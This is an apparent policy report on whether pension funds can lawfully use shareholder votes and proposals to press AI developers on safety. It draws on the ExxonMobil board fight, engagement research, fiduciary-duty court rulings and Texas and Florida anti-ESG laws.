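The public funds in the table are CalSTRS, CalPERS and New York State's fund. Karsner finished 73 million votes ahead of Oberhelman, or 1.7 percent of all shares. *Was the Exxon Fight a Bellwether?* (Ball, Miller and Westcott, 2021) reports that BlackRock held 283 million shares, so without BlackRock's votes Karsner would have lost and Goff would have been at risk.

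Runevad's result gives a rough idea of what the public funds could have achieved alone. They and the British manager Legal & General supported him, but none of the three big index managers did, and he won about a tenth of the shares voted. The public funds gave the campaign early credibility, but it needed the index managers' votes to win.

BlackRock and Vanguard both cited the board's lack of energy experience and the company's long-term prospects to justify their votes. Van Wert notes that climate proposals at the same meeting did much better when investors could treat them as governance questions. A proposal for a report on climate lobbying won 64.2 percent of the vote, while one for an audit of the company's environmental spending won 5.4 percent.

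### What ExxonMobil did next

In January 2022 ExxonMobil set a goal of net zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, which left out the much larger emissions from customers burning its fuel. Before the contest it had planned to spend about $3 billion over five years on lower-carbon technology. By late 2024 the plan had grown to up to $30 billion by 2030, and a year later the company cut it to about $20 billion. The tax credits for carbon capture and hydrogen that Congress expanded in 2022 encouraged the increase, and the new directors may have as well.

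The company also bought Denbury, which owned a network of carbon dioxide pipelines, for $4.9 billion in 2023. In 2024 it paid about $60 billion for Pioneer Natural Resources, a shale oil producer. That was three times what ExxonMobil now plans to spend on lower-carbon projects by 2030, and all three of Engine No. 1's directors were on the board at the time. They had not necessarily failed, because Engine No. 1 had objected to expensive oil and Pioneer's was cheap to produce. The purchase could satisfy investors who had voted for better returns, but it gave those who had hoped for less oil reason to be disappointed.

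ExxonMobil earned a record $56 billion in 2022, mostly because Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up energy prices, so its profits do not show whether the campaign's financial argument was right either.

In January 2024 ExxonMobil sued two small investors, Arjuna Capital and the Dutch group Follow This, to keep their proposal for faster emissions reductions off the ballot. The investors withdrew the proposal within weeks, but the company continued the case until Arjuna promised not to submit such a proposal again. CalPERS responded by voting against all twelve directors, including the three it had helped to elect, and Norway's fund opposed the lead independent director. Shareholders re-elected the whole board.

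ExxonMobil has since made it harder for another campaign against its board to succeed. In September 2025 SEC staff accepted its plan to let small shareholders give a standing instruction to vote with the board. Individuals own roughly 40 percent or more of the company, and many of them had never voted. In 2026 it also sought to move its legal home from New Jersey to Texas, where companies can require anyone who files a proposal to own $1 million or 3 percent of their stock.

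### How often engagement succeeds

Two famous victories are weak evidence of how often engagement succeeds. *Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015), the best-known study of engagement, examines the records of one large asset manager that pressed 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009. It reports that 18 percent of the manager's 2,152 attempts succeeded, half of those within a year. The success rate was 24 percent for requests about governance and 13 percent for environmental and social ones. At the 13 percent rate, a fund that made a safety request to six AI developers should expect less than one success.

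Shares in companies that agreed to a request beat those of similar-sized companies by 7.1 percent over the following year, and the study found no market reaction to failed attempts. This is some reassurance for trustees who worry that engagement wastes members' money. But companies with the capacity to change were more likely to agree, and they might have done well anyway.

Joint efforts have a much better record. *Coordinated Engagements* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2026) reports that the same manager's environmental and social requests succeeded 45.2 percent of the time when it worked with others and 2.8 percent when it worked alone. The study mainly covers 31 campaigns that the Principles for Responsible Investment coordinated at 960 companies in 63 countries. The success rate was 52.7 percent, and naming a lead investor raised it by 23 to 31 percent. The network decided which campaigns had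 leaders, so the result does not simply reflect confident investors volunteering for easy cases. However, most of the campaigns with leaders came later, and companies' attitudes may have changed by then. The study finds it unlikely that investors' growing experience explains the difference.

A success in this study could also be modest. Many campaigns scored each company's policies and disclosures before and after the talks, and counted any rise as a success. By that standard, a campaign could succeed if an AI developer published a longer safety policy.

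The success rates also suffer from selection bias, because investors do not choose companies or topics at random. One campaign, on companies' climate lobbying, succeeded at every company it approached. Dimson and colleagues attribute this to worldwide support for limiting global warming, so many of the companies might have improved without being contacted. The companies the network targeted already had better environmental and social ratings than their peers.

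Suppose investors ask 20 AI companies to publish their test results and 12 do, a success rate of 60 percent. If 11 of 20 similar companies that nobody asked also publish, perhaps because a new law is coming, the investors probably changed the behaviour of only one company. If they picked the 20 because those companies already seemed willing to publish, they may have changed nothing.

Other research finds smaller effects. Bhandari and colleagues list nine studies, mostly from the 1990s, that found very limited effects from shareholder proposals, although later work found that companies had become more likely to carry them out. *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?* (Heath et al., 2023) found that socially responsible funds bought companies that already polluted less and treated workers better, but did not improve those companies' conduct afterwards. *Can investor coalitions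 drive corporate climate action?* (Hastreiter, 2024) warns that companies may leave most of their promised emissions cuts until late. An AI developer could delay in a similar way by promising outside testing only for the model after next.

### Would the same methods work on AI developers?

Shareholders could win both campaigns because most of the companies gave each share one vote. At one company in the proxy access campaign, the chief executive controlled 84 percent of the votes, and the city's proposal never got more than 9 percent in four attempts. Founders have similar protection at Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon are the only large listed developers without it.

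ExxonMobil's shareholders were also unhappy with their returns. Few AI investors have had such a poor decade, though Microsoft's have had a poor year. The value of Norway's stake implies that Microsoft was worth about $2.8 trillion at the end of June 2026, roughly a quarter less than a year earlier. Unhappy shareholders would not necessarily help safety. They might back directors who would slow the expansion of data centres if they think Microsoft is spending too much on them, but they will want models released sooner if they think it has fallen behind its rivals.

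At ExxonMobil, the financial and climate arguments both favoured less drilling for oil that was expensive to extract. The closest equivalent in AI is the argument that an accident would cost the developer money through lawsuits and lost customers. That argument rests on a forecast, whereas Engine No. 1 could point to ten years of losses.

A clear demand is the easiest condition to meet. The request for proxy access fit in one sentence, and anyone could check whether a company had adopted it. A request for published outside tests before each major release would be just as clear. Funds could send the same request to Microsoft and Amazon, as New York did with its 75 companies, and compare the answers. A call for "climate competent" directors worked at ExxonMobil partly because the board had an obvious gap. Technology companies already have directors who know the industry, so a fund would have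 to explain what kind of safety experience is missing.

Funds would have the most trouble finding allies. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street controlled close to 30 percent of the votes cast at ExxonMobil in 2021. Since then they have opposed nearly every AI proposal, and the Texas suit and the SEC's investigation have given them reasons to be cautious. Average support for the New York City funds' own proposals fell from 35 percent in 2022 to 21 percent in 2024, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Voting Support for NYC Pension Proxy Proposals Continues to Wane*. It fell again to 16 percent in fiscal 2025.

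The voting rules, however, have become more favorable to challengers. Since 2022 both sides' candidates in a contest have appeared on the same card, so shareholders can easily choose some from each. Challengers have won at least one seat in 48 percent of these elections, up from 39 percent before, according to *How Three Years of the Universal Proxy Card Rules Have Changed Proxy* (2025). Shareholders would keep the right to run candidates even if Rule 14a-8 were abolished. Cost is not a serious obstacle either, since a $12.5 million campaign would use less than 0.004 percent of the assets of New York City's funds. But without the index managers' votes, a safety candidate at Microsoft might lose, as Runevad did.

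A fund needs fewer allies to reach a settlement than to win a vote. In fiscal 2025, New York City's funds filed proposals at 27 companies and withdrew 16 after the companies agreed to act, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Corporate Governance and Responsible Investment*. Microsoft has far less to lose by publishing the results of an outside test than by giving up a board seat. If it agreed to publish them, a fund could cite that agreement when asking Amazon to do the same.

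## Court rulings on what pension trustees may pursue

Fiduciary duty limits what pension trustees may try to achieve with members' money, through votes and shareholder proposals as well as investment choices. Trustees therefore need a legally acceptable reason before their fund asks Microsoft, for example, to publish outside tests of its AI models. Since 2020, courts in London, New York, Texas and Oklahoma have ruled in disputes over pension funds and climate change, energy or Israel. No court appears to have ruled on a fund that pressed a company over AI safety.

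### Prudence, loyalty and the exclusive-benefit rule

The duty of prudence requires trustees to investigate, take expert advice where they need it and weigh the costs before deciding, as a careful person who knew the subject would. The duty of loyalty governs whose interests they serve. The exclusive-benefit rule is a strict form of loyalty, under which trustees may use the fund only to provide benefits and pay the reasonable costs of running it. A state treasurer who researches an investment thoroughly but buys it to win an election meets the duty of prudence and breaches the duty of loyalty.

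Different laws impose these duties on different funds:

- American private employers' plans come under ERISA, a federal law of 1974. According to Willkie's *Spence v. American Airlines* (2026), the law is still evolving on how far a prudent trustee may take ESG factors into account.
- American state and city funds are exempt from ERISA. State constitutions, statutes and court decisions govern them, often in similar words.
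- Trust law governs most British private workplace schemes. Local authorities run the Local Government Pension Scheme, whose 89 funds in England and Wales cover about five million past and present employees. The scheme is not technically a trust, but the authorities have similar duties.

State judges may draw on ERISA rulings but don't have to follow them, so a case about a private employer's pension plan can affect a public fund. None of these laws governs Norway's wealth fund, which follows its mandate from parliament and the finance ministry.

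### American Airlines and its manager's votes

In 2023 Bryan Spence, a pilot, sued American Airlines over its 401(k) plans, in which workers' retirement savings rise and fall with the investments. He objected that the plans' managers, chiefly BlackRock, voted the plans' shares in support of ESG aims. BlackRock was also one of the airline's largest shareholders.

Judge Reed O'Connor of the federal court in northern Texas heard the case without a jury and ruled in January 2025. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Spence v. American Airlines, Inc*, he found that the airline had been disloyal because it let its ties to BlackRock and its own corporate goals, such as cleaner aviation fuel, influence how it oversaw the plans. It had also failed to look properly into BlackRock's ESG activities. But he found that it had not been imprudent, because it followed the usual practice of the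 industry, a result he called "shocking". A trustee who votes as other large funds do therefore has some defence against a claim of imprudence, but not against a claim of disloyalty.

Ropes & Gray's *Final Judgment in Spence v. American Airlines* (2025) explains that the airline paid no damages because the plaintiffs could not show that its disloyalty had caused an actual loss. Instead, O'Connor permanently barred the airline from allowing votes, proposals or other stewardship "motivated by or directed towards non-pecuniary ends" that were not in members' exclusive financial interest. He also ordered it to add two independent members to the committee that runs the plans. In February 2026 he clarified parts of the order, refused to reconsider it and awarded about $4.6 million in legal fees, even though the plaintiffs had not proved a loss.

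The order binds only the airline's plans, and other courts need not follow a trial judge. Its reasoning would still be a problem for a trustee who wants to prevent an AI disaster for humanity's sake. OCPA's *Court ruling a warning for Oklahoma state pensions* quotes Judge O'Connor as writing that ERISA does not let a trustee pursue a non-financial interest "no matter how noble". The House of Representatives has also passed a bill to curb ESG investing by ERISA plans, and the Labor Department intends to replace a more permissive Biden-era rule, according to Willkie.

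### New York City's sale of fossil-fuel shares

Four city employees and an advocacy group sued three of New York City's five pension funds in May 2023, according to the NYC Comptroller's *NYC Pension Funds Lawsuit Challenging Fossil Fuel Divestment* (2023). The funds had decided to sell their shares in owners of fossil-fuel reserves. The employees argued that the trustees had breached their duties by moving money into "green" investments.

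An appeals court unanimously upheld the dismissal of the case without deciding whether the sale was proper. *Wong v New York City Empls.' Retirement Sys* (New York Appellate Division, First Department, 2025) explains that the city's plans promise a fixed monthly payment, so the employees would receive the same pension however the investments performed. The employees also had no evidence that the funds would run short or that the city could not cover a shortfall. The judges took this reasoning from a US Supreme Court ruling on a private plan. They added that investment decisions belong to politically accountable trustees, and that neither courts nor the legislature may intrude on them.

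New York's highest court refused to hear a further appeal on 21 October 2025, which NYC Comptroller (2025) called a "clear and decisive victory". The funds won, but the outcome did not establish that trustees may sell shares for the sake of the climate. A city worker who sued over Mark Levine's letter to Anthropic would probably lose for the same reason the four employees did. Taxpayers, who would have to cover any loss, can vote Levine out of office.

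### Oklahoma's "dual purpose"

Don Keenan, a retired state employee, challenged Oklahoma's Energy Discrimination Elimination Act of 2022, a law aimed at ESG investing. It requires state bodies to drop financial companies that boycott the energy industry. The trustees of the public employees' fund exempted themselves, estimating that the changes would cost $9.7 million. The state treasurer, Todd Russ, urged them to reconsider, arguing that better returns could make up for the cost. Companies on his boycott list managed 64 percent of the fund's assets, according to Ballotpedia (2026).

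In April 2026 the Oklahoma Supreme Court ruled for Keenan, who had died during the appeal. The opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *Keenan v. Russ*, relies on a clause of the state constitution that reserves pension assets for the "exclusive purpose" of paying for benefits, refunds, investment management and administration. The law gave trustees a second purpose, ending boycotts of energy companies, so the court held it unconstitutional as applied to that fund, the law's largest target in the case. The court applied a rule similar to the one in the American Airlines ruling, which Russ had earlier welcomed as support for his law.

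Five justices formed the majority, three dissented and one did not take part. Only one dissenter defended the law on its merits, arguing that the constitution tells trustees to invest "as provided by law" and so leaves the legislature to decide which investments are acceptable. The other two objected to deciding the case at all. One of them noted that Russ had no power to make the fund sell anything.

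The same clause would probably invalidate an Oklahoma law that ordered the fund to campaign for AI safety for the public's benefit, or one that ordered it to support AI companies because the state wanted their data centres. The court declined to define the trustees' fiduciary duty more generally, but it treated the exclusive purpose as the principle that controls their investment discretion. Trustees who adopted a public-safety goal on their own initiative would therefore also be open to legal challenge.

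### Britain's two-part test

British law leaves some room for non-financial aims. In 2016 the government told local authorities not to use their pension funds to boycott foreign nations or British defence companies, unless the government had imposed sanctions. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign and Jacqueline Lewis, a member of a local government pension scheme, asked the courts to strike down that guidance.

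In April 2020, the UK Supreme Court ruled for the claimants by three votes to two in *R (on the application of Palestine Solidarity Campaign Ltd and another)*. Lord Wilson held that ministers could tell local authorities how to take non-financial considerations into account, but not which investments to avoid. He also rejected the government's claim that the funds were public money, reasoning that employees earn their pensions and so the money is theirs. According to the court's press summary, the two dissenting judges thought that Parliament had meant to protect the public interest too, and that people abroad might mistake a fund's boycott for British policy.

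The unchallenged part of the guidance contained a test that the Law Commission, the official law reform body, had proposed in 2014. Trustees may act on a purely non-financial concern if

- they have good reason to think that members would share it, and
- the decision does not risk significant financial harm to the fund.

Lord Carnwath, who agreed with Lord Wilson, wrote that this test was now generally accepted as lawful. Trustees do not need to apply it to risks that affect returns, because they should consider those risks anyway.

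Parliament later reversed the result on foreign and defence policy through the *Public Service Pensions and Judicial Offices Act 2022*, which lets ministers issue guidance or directions against investment decisions that are improper in light of that policy. The Act did not abolish the two-part test, but it could affect a local authority that wanted to sell its shares in an AI company because the company supplied Britain's armed forces.

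Suppose a survey finds that 80 percent of a council fund's members want outsiders to test AI models, but only 45 percent want companies to delay releasing them. The fund would have good evidence that members agree on testing, but no evidence that they agree on delay. If members did back a delay, and the delay cut Microsoft's value by 2 percent, a fund with 4 percent of its money in Microsoft would lose 0.08 percent, or £800,000 for every £1 billion it holds. The Supreme Court gave no figure for "significant" harm, but a fund could plausibly argue that this loss is too small to count.

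The LGPS Scheme Advisory Board's *Fiduciary duty in the LGPS* (2026) reports legal advice from January 2025 that trustees may consider members' views but cannot let them override the duty to earn suitable returns. The board, which advises on the local government scheme, also warns against letting councillors' or ministers' political opinions drive investment decisions.

### How easily trustees can defend each request

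Under the exclusive-benefit rule, an American trustee has to explain how a request would make or save money for the fund, which gets harder the more the request costs the company. Suppose an accident would cut Microsoft's share price by 30 percent. A request that costs the company 0.2 percent of its value pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the accident by at least 0.2 divided by 30, or about 0.7 percentage points. The costs below are invented.

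| Request | Cost to the company | Cut in the chance of an accident that would cover the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish test results | 0.01% of its value | 0.03 points |
| Make a board committee responsible for AI risk | 0.02% | 0.07 points |
| Let outsiders test each model | 0.2% | 0.7 points |
| Delay a profitable release | 2% | 6.7 points |

Trustees can defend a request for disclosure even if it prevents no accidents. Investors need to know about a company's risks to judge what its shares are worth, and a trustee who thinks Microsoft is safe can still want the evidence. Trustees can defend a request about board oversight on similar grounds, because directors cannot price or insure against a danger they do not know about. Majority Action expects new AI laws in California, New York, Colorado and Illinois to strengthen investors' case for such requests, since a company that breaks them can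 face penalties.

To support independent testing, trustees need some evidence that outsiders find faults the company's own staff miss. They can cite lawsuits and lost customers after past failures in software or other industries, though these give only a rough idea of what an AI accident would cost.

A delay is much harder to justify. If the chance of the accident was only 5 percent, eliminating it would not be worth a delay that cost 2 percent of Microsoft's value. Trustees would have to show that the accident was more likely or more damaging, or that the delay would cost less. They might succeed if a company was about to release a model that had failed its safety tests, because the company could expect lawsuits and a costly withdrawal. A demand that every developer wait until AI is "safe" would be difficult to defend.

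Advisory votes are not binding, but a trustee who supports a delay still needs to believe that it would be worthwhile. If the vote is unlikely to cause the delay, it is also unlikely to prevent the accident, so its expected benefit falls along with its expected cost.

### The record a trustee needs

The court in the American Airlines case based its decision largely on the airline's failure to investigate how its investment manager voted the retirement plan's shares and to keep its corporate interests separate from its duties to the plan. A fund that expects a challenge should write down its reasons before it votes or sends a letter.

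If a fund with $1 billion of Microsoft shares wants to propose outside testing, its file should describe a specific accident and explain how it would reduce Microsoft's profits. If testing costs 0.2 percent of the company's value, the fund would bear $2 million of that cost and spend perhaps $50,000 on staff time. By comparison, a 30 percent fall in the share price would cost it $300 million. The staff should then estimate, as a range, how much testing would reduce the chance of the accident, and explain what evidence would change their minds. The file should also include advice from someone who disagrees, and compare testing with cheaper options such as a private meeting.

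The trustees should also record who first suggested the proposal and why. In the American Airlines case, the judge objected that the company's own goals had influenced its management of the plans. An elected official's campaign promises could influence a public fund in the same way. If a state treasurer promises in a speech to "stop dangerous AI" and staff produce the financial analysis a month later, a plaintiff will quote the speech. Trustees who vote against every safety proposal to please a governor who wants AI investment have the same weakness in their defence.

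A fund that leaves voting to an outside manager needs to review the manager's votes. It should ask how the manager decided on each AI proposal and whether the manager does business with the company. The review protects the trustees whichever way the manager votes.

### Is protecting the whole portfolio a financial aim?

Trustees can more easily justify costly requests if they are allowed to count an accident's effect on their other investments. If a portfolio had 4 percent in Microsoft and the accident also cut the value of everything else in it by 2 percent, a delay would break even if it lowered the chance of the accident by about 2.6 percentage points, instead of 6.7. None of the four rulings settles whether trustees may count those wider losses.

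Supporters argue that a dollar lost on bank shares reduces the money available for pensions as much as a dollar lost on Microsoft. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law for private trusts that most American states have adopted, requires trustees to judge each investment as part of the whole portfolio. Trustees often accept a lower return on one holding to protect the rest, for example when they buy insurance against a market crash. Even O'Connor's order, which requires the airline's managers to vote to maximise the long-term returns of members' "investments", does not explicitly require them to consider each company separately.

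Opponents answer that insurance pays out under a contract, while nobody can show that a vote for delay at one company will protect a bank. The same order requires the airline to certify that its managers pursue only "provable financial performance", and an estimate about an unprecedented accident would probably fail that standard. Opponents also fear that officials could describe almost any social cause as a risk to the whole economy. In a 401(k) plan, members choose their own funds, so a worker who has put everything into a technology fund would bear the cost of a delay and get none of the benefit to banks.

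Most public pension funds invest one pool of money for everyone, so the objection about members' choices carries little weight for them. The fear of pretexts is a reason to demand evidence, not to ignore losses that trustees have good grounds to expect. The supporters have the better argument in principle, because the gains are financial and go to the same fund. But those gains are very hard to prove, especially for the expensive requests that most need the portfolio argument.

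The British government has moved towards the supporters' view. In December 2025 the pensions minister, Torsten Bell, promised statutory guidance after the Labour MP Liam Byrne proposed that trustees be free to consider system-wide effects, IPE reported. The House of Lords rejected the power to issue it, according to Linklaters' *Pension Schemes Act 2026*, so the government published draft guidance without statutory force in November 2026.

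Conway reports in *Govt launches trustee fiduciary duty guidance consultation* that the draft guidance recognises financial risks to single investments, the portfolio and the economy, including risks that are hard to quantify, and lists technological developments among its examples. Under the draft, trustees may also consider members' future living costs where there is a credible financial link, and may work with other investors on dangers that no scheme can manage alone. A British trustee could use this to argue for testing AI models that might help attackers shut down a power grid, since such an attack would hurt many holdings and could raise members' bills.

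The draft does not change the law. In UK Parliament's *Workplace Pensions* (2026), the Conservative MP Peter Bedford asked whether the government had assessed how members' savings would be affected if trustees accepted lower returns because of "systemic risk". Bell cited no assessment, but replied that the guidance creates no new duties, protections or liabilities and that trustees still decide. Bedford's worry applies more to moving money into weaker investments than to voting the shares a fund already owns. The law firm Slaughter and May had suggested in *Pensions Essentials* (2026) that such guidance could go beyond what trustees currently need to consider.

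The guidance will not apply directly to local government funds, though the LGPS Scheme Advisory Board expects them to take it into account. Under the guidance and the two-part test together, those funds could treat damage to the portfolio as a financial risk and members' fear of being killed or injured as a shared concern. American trustees under an exclusive-benefit rule have no equivalent way to consider the deaths and would have to justify the request by the money it could save.

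## Texas and the state laws against ESG investing

Trustees in many Republican-led states have to obey newer laws against ESG investing as well as the general duties that courts enforce. Texas passed one in 2021 to penalise financial firms that shun its oil and gas industry. Florida's 2023 law limits the reasons for which a public fund may invest or vote, so it already applies to any vote a Florida pension fund casts on AI.

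### BlackRock on and off the Texas blacklist

Texas's Senate Bill 13 covers five public pension systems and the Permanent School Fund, an endowment for the state's public schools. They must sell their securities in any financial company that boycotts energy companies and does not stop within 90 days of a warning. A fund may keep the securities if selling them would probably lose money or cause its returns to deviate from its benchmark.

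The definition of a boycott is broad, as the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas noted in *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hegar* (2026). It includes refusing to deal with a company, or taking "any action that is intended to penalize" it, because the company produces or uses fossil fuels and has not pledged to exceed legal environmental standards. Shunning a company because it does business with such a firm also counts. Investors are exempt if they have an "ordinary business purpose".

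The state comptroller, an elected official, decides which companies are boycotting. The comptroller may ask a company for a written denial, and must presume the company is boycotting if it does not answer within 60 days. Glenn Hegar, then comptroller, published the first list in August 2022, and it included BlackRock. The list has more than 300 names, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

On 19 March 2024 the Permanent School Fund told BlackRock that it was withdrawing about $8.5 billion, or 16 percent of the fund's $53 billion. Aaron Kinsey, chair of the State Board of Education, said the 2021 law required this, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas School Fund Pulls $8.5 Billion Investment From BlackRock* (2024). But BNN Bloomberg reports that the corporation that manages the fund attributed the withdrawal to a newly adopted investment plan that dropped emerging markets and cut other foreign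 shares, which BlackRock had been managing. If so, BlackRock might have lost much of the money even without the law.

A statement by the corporation's chairman, Tom Maynard, made the financial explanation less convincing. According to S&P Global, he said that companies pushing "anti-Texas policies and woke indoctrination" had no place in public education, even as investments.

Hegar took BlackRock off the list in June 2025, after the company left two climate groups, and called the result a "meaningful victory". BlackRock has since courted the state's leaders. Bernd reports that in May 2026 its chief executive, Larry Fink, appeared with Governor Greg Abbott to announce $30 million to train 12,000 Texans in electrical trades. Texas needs the electricians to build data centres.

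### Is the law about speech or spending?

A business association sued Texas in 2024 on behalf of members including two blacklisted investment firms, Etho Capital and Sphere. Etho had joined a climate strike in 2019, and Sphere had taken part in an online march against oil companies.

Judge Alan Albright struck down the law in February 2026. He held that the words "any action" could cover speeches, advocacy and membership in like-minded groups, all of which the First Amendment protects. He also found the law too vague for companies to know how to comply. Hegar had blacklisted companies that gave ordinary business reasons for their decisions, without explaining why he did not believe them.

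Texas appealed, and on 29 May the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit suspended Albright's order in a single sentence (*American Sustainable Business Council v. Hegar*, 2026). Judge James Ho wrote separately that the law "is about spending, not speech". He argued that the government can require universities that take its money not to discriminate, so Texas can refuse to invest with firms that discriminate against energy companies. Another appeals court had accepted similar reasoning in 2022, when it upheld an Arkansas law against boycotts of Israel.

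Texas resumed enforcing the law, according to *Texas resumes enforcing fossil fuel 'boycotter' law after appeals court action* (Pierog, 2026). The Climate Litigation Database's entry for *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hancock* lists no decision yet on the appeal itself.

Ho's argument applies well to a manager that refuses to buy oil shares, but less well to how Hegar ran the list, because he had said publicly that companies could get off it by leaving groups that advocate sustainable investing. A manager can belong to such a group and still buy every oil stock in the index. Investors who press companies through votes and joint statements, without selling shares, therefore have a stronger free-speech claim than those who sell.

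### What Texas borrowers paid

The best evidence on the cost of these laws comes from municipal bonds rather than pensions. Cities and school districts usually hire a bank as underwriter to sell their bonds. In September 2021 five of the largest underwriters stopped working for Texas governments, which had relied on them for about 35 percent of their borrowing.

*Gas, Guns, and Governments* (Garrett and Ivanov, 2023) measured how the banks' departure affected borrowing costs by comparing borrowers that had depended on those banks with borrowers that had not. Between 2007 and 2016, the school district in Mesquite, near Dallas, used none of the five banks, while the one in Pflugerville, near Austin, placed 70 percent of its bonds through them. If the departure raised costs, districts like Pflugerville should have begun to pay more relative to districts like Mesquite. Garrett and Ivanov also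 checked whether the same gap had opened in other states, in case investors everywhere had turned against the big banks' clients.

The gap appeared only in Texas. Borrowers that had used the five banks for most of their bonds paid up to 0.41 percentage points more in interest, when the average rate was about 2 percent. Fewer banks bid at their auctions. The increase averaged 0.144 points across all Texas borrowers. They borrowed $31.8 billion in the first eight months, so the increase adds up to $504 million over the life of the bonds, or $284 million if they repay as early as they can.

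Those two figures differ only in when the borrowers repay. The statistical uncertainty is larger than the gap between them. Based on the standard error that Garrett and Ivanov report, the $504 million could plausibly be anything from about $90 million to $920 million.

A Texas law against firms that restrict business with the gun industry also took effect that day. Several of the departing banks had policies on guns, and JPMorgan Chase, one of the five, was not on the first energy blacklist. The gun law may therefore have caused much of the increase.

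The effect may also have faded. Garrett and Ivanov ended their sample in April 2022 because Citigroup underwrote a $1.2 billion airport deal that month and JPMorgan certified in May that it complied with both laws. Texas governments owed $446 billion in August 2025, according to IEEFA's *Anti-ESG Legislation* (2026). If the extra 0.144 points had lasted until they had refinanced all of that debt, they would pay about $640 million more a year. Justin Marlowe, who directs a centre on municipal finance at the University of Chicago, told The Bond Buyer that the study showed an impact but that nobody knew whether it had lasted.

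Supporters of the laws have mostly attacked a different study. In March 2024 a Texas business group estimated that the state had lost more than 3,000 jobs because of the laws, according to InvestmentNews' *Texas anti-ESG laws costing state more than $700M, study says* (2024). Isaac and Ginn (2024), in *Texas Anti-ESG Laws Are Working as Intended*, showed that the estimate relied on state data that officials later corrected. The correction greatly weakens the estimate, because the underwriting fee in 2022 and 2023 was $6.38 per $1,000 of bonds, not $12.03, compared with an average of $6.03 in earlier years.

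It weakens Garrett and Ivanov's much less. Isaac and Ginn argue that weaker competition should raise fees before interest rates, and that fees did not rise. But auction records show that fewer banks were bidding, and interest is the bigger expense. By Isaac and Ginn's figures, the total cost of issuing bonds rose by $1.46 per $1,000, which would add a one-time $46 million to $31.8 billion of borrowing. An extra 0.144 percentage points of interest would add the same amount every year.

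Taxpayers bore these costs through their cities and school districts. The studies did not measure whether Texas pension funds earned less after dropping blacklisted managers.

### Did the laws change how asset managers vote?

BlackRock's departure from the climate groups is the clearest case. Hegar said what a company had to do to get off the list, BlackRock did it, and he removed it. But BlackRock left one of the groups, the Net Zero Asset Managers Initiative, in January 2025, about six weeks after Texas sued it over coal, and a congressional committee had also been investigating the company. The $8.5 billion was less than 0.1 percent of the assets BlackRock managed. BlackRock probably had more reason to fear that other states would follow Texas, since 16 had proposed or passed similar laws by the end of 2022.

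The evidence that the Texas blacklist changed votes is weaker. Support for environmental and social proposals peaked in 2021, according to Ballotpedia's *No ESG-related shareholder proposals pass in 2026 proxy season*. The blacklist did not exist until August 2022, so it cannot have started the decline unless managers anticipated it. The number of ESG proposals also kept rising until 2023, and support may have fallen because more of them were weak.

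A researcher could separate these causes by comparing managers that had large contracts with Republican-led states to managers that had few. If the laws mattered, support should have fallen further among managers with more business to lose. No such study appears to exist.

### Would a vote for AI testing be legal in Florida?

Whereas Texas penalises firms for what they do, the Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 3* (2023) lets a fund's trustees consider only "pecuniary" factors when they invest or vote. These are factors that the trustees prudently determine are "expected to have a material effect on the risk or returns of an investment". The definition excludes furthering "any social, political, or ideological interests". The law firm Simpson Thacher called this the most far-reaching anti-ESG law so far, according to InvestmentNews' *Florida's new law makes ESG murkier*.

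A vote for independent testing at Microsoft could be legal, but trustees would need evidence that an accident could seriously hurt the company's share price and that outside tests would make one less likely. The law lets them use a time horizon that suits the pension fund, so they can count an accident that might be ten years away. They must disregard the people it might kill, so the legality of a vote depends on the reason for it.

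| Reason for the vote | Vote on testing | Legal in Florida? |
|---|---|---|
| An accident would cost Microsoft lawsuits and customers | For | Probably |
| Testing would cost Microsoft more than it saves | Against | Probably |
| An accident would hurt the fund's bank shares | For | Unclear |
| An accident could kill people | For | No |
| The governor wants more data centres | Against | No |

The bank shares are a hard case because the definition refers to "an investment". A trustee could argue that bank shares are investments too. An opponent could reply that a vote at Microsoft should concern the investment in Microsoft.

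The rule also covers the decision whether to vote, so a fund cannot avoid the problem by abstaining. Pension funds must report on their voting policies every two years, and the attorney general can ask a court to stop violations. Motives are hard to prove, so an attorney general has considerable freedom to choose whose votes to question. A Florida fund that supports testing should expect scrutiny and keep a written financial analysis.

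### Whose politics?

Supporters of these laws have a good principle. Isaac and Ginn point out that private investors can accept lower returns for a cause they believe in, while taxpayers often have no say in how officials invest their money. A teacher who dislikes how her state pension fund votes can't move her pension to another fund. Texans can vote out their comptroller, but not a manager in New York who votes the state's shares. Oklahoma's treasurer, Todd Russ, says his state's law protects local industries from banks that might refuse to serve them, according to Bond Case Briefs (2024).

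Opponents argue that the laws are political too. Democracy Forward, which represented the business association in Texas, argues that Senate Bill 13 threatened the freedom to invest and punished people for talking about the risks of fossil fuels. Texas pensioners chose neither to defend the oil industry nor to fight climate change with their savings. Oklahoma's Supreme Court struck down a similar law, as it applied to the state employees' pension fund, because it gave trustees a second purpose.

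The supporters' principle therefore justifies Florida's rule better than Texas's. A Florida trustee who dropped a manager to punish "woke indoctrination" would break Florida's law. Texas has a better case for the school endowment than for its pension funds, because the endowment's money is public and voters elect the State Board of Education. Pension money belongs to the people who earned it, many of whom may disagree with the majority of voters.

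### Could AI safety become the next target?

Texas legislators could write a similar law for AI with little new drafting. They could copy the clause on "any action" in Senate Bill 13, which came from a 2017 Texas law against boycotts of Israel. Such a law would most obviously apply to a manager that refused to own AI companies. A vote for outside tests might also count as an action meant to penalise a developer. The manager could claim an ordinary business purpose, but Hegar rejected that defence from several energy investors.

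The existing law may already affect some AI proposals. Texas is building gas plants to power its data centres. If a manager voted to make Amazon stop buying electricity from gas plants, the comptroller could call the vote an attempt to limit business with fossil fuel companies. Asking Amazon to publish a model's safety test results does not involve fossil fuels, so a fund that cares mainly about safety would benefit from keeping that request separate from any request about energy.

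Conservatives have also made demands of AI companies. The National Legal and Policy Center filed the proposals on AI data that won more than 10 percent of the vote at both Alphabet and Meta in 2026. Anti-ESG proposals averaged about 1.7 percent in the season through May, while pro-ESG proposals averaged 13.3 percent. Many investors who reject most conservative proposals evidently supported these two.

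According to Open MIC's *AI and Misinformation*, the sustainable investor Vancity's misinformation proposal at Alphabet cited Marsha Blackburn, a Republican US senator who accused one of Google's models of inventing criminal allegations about her and told the company to "shut it down until you can control it".

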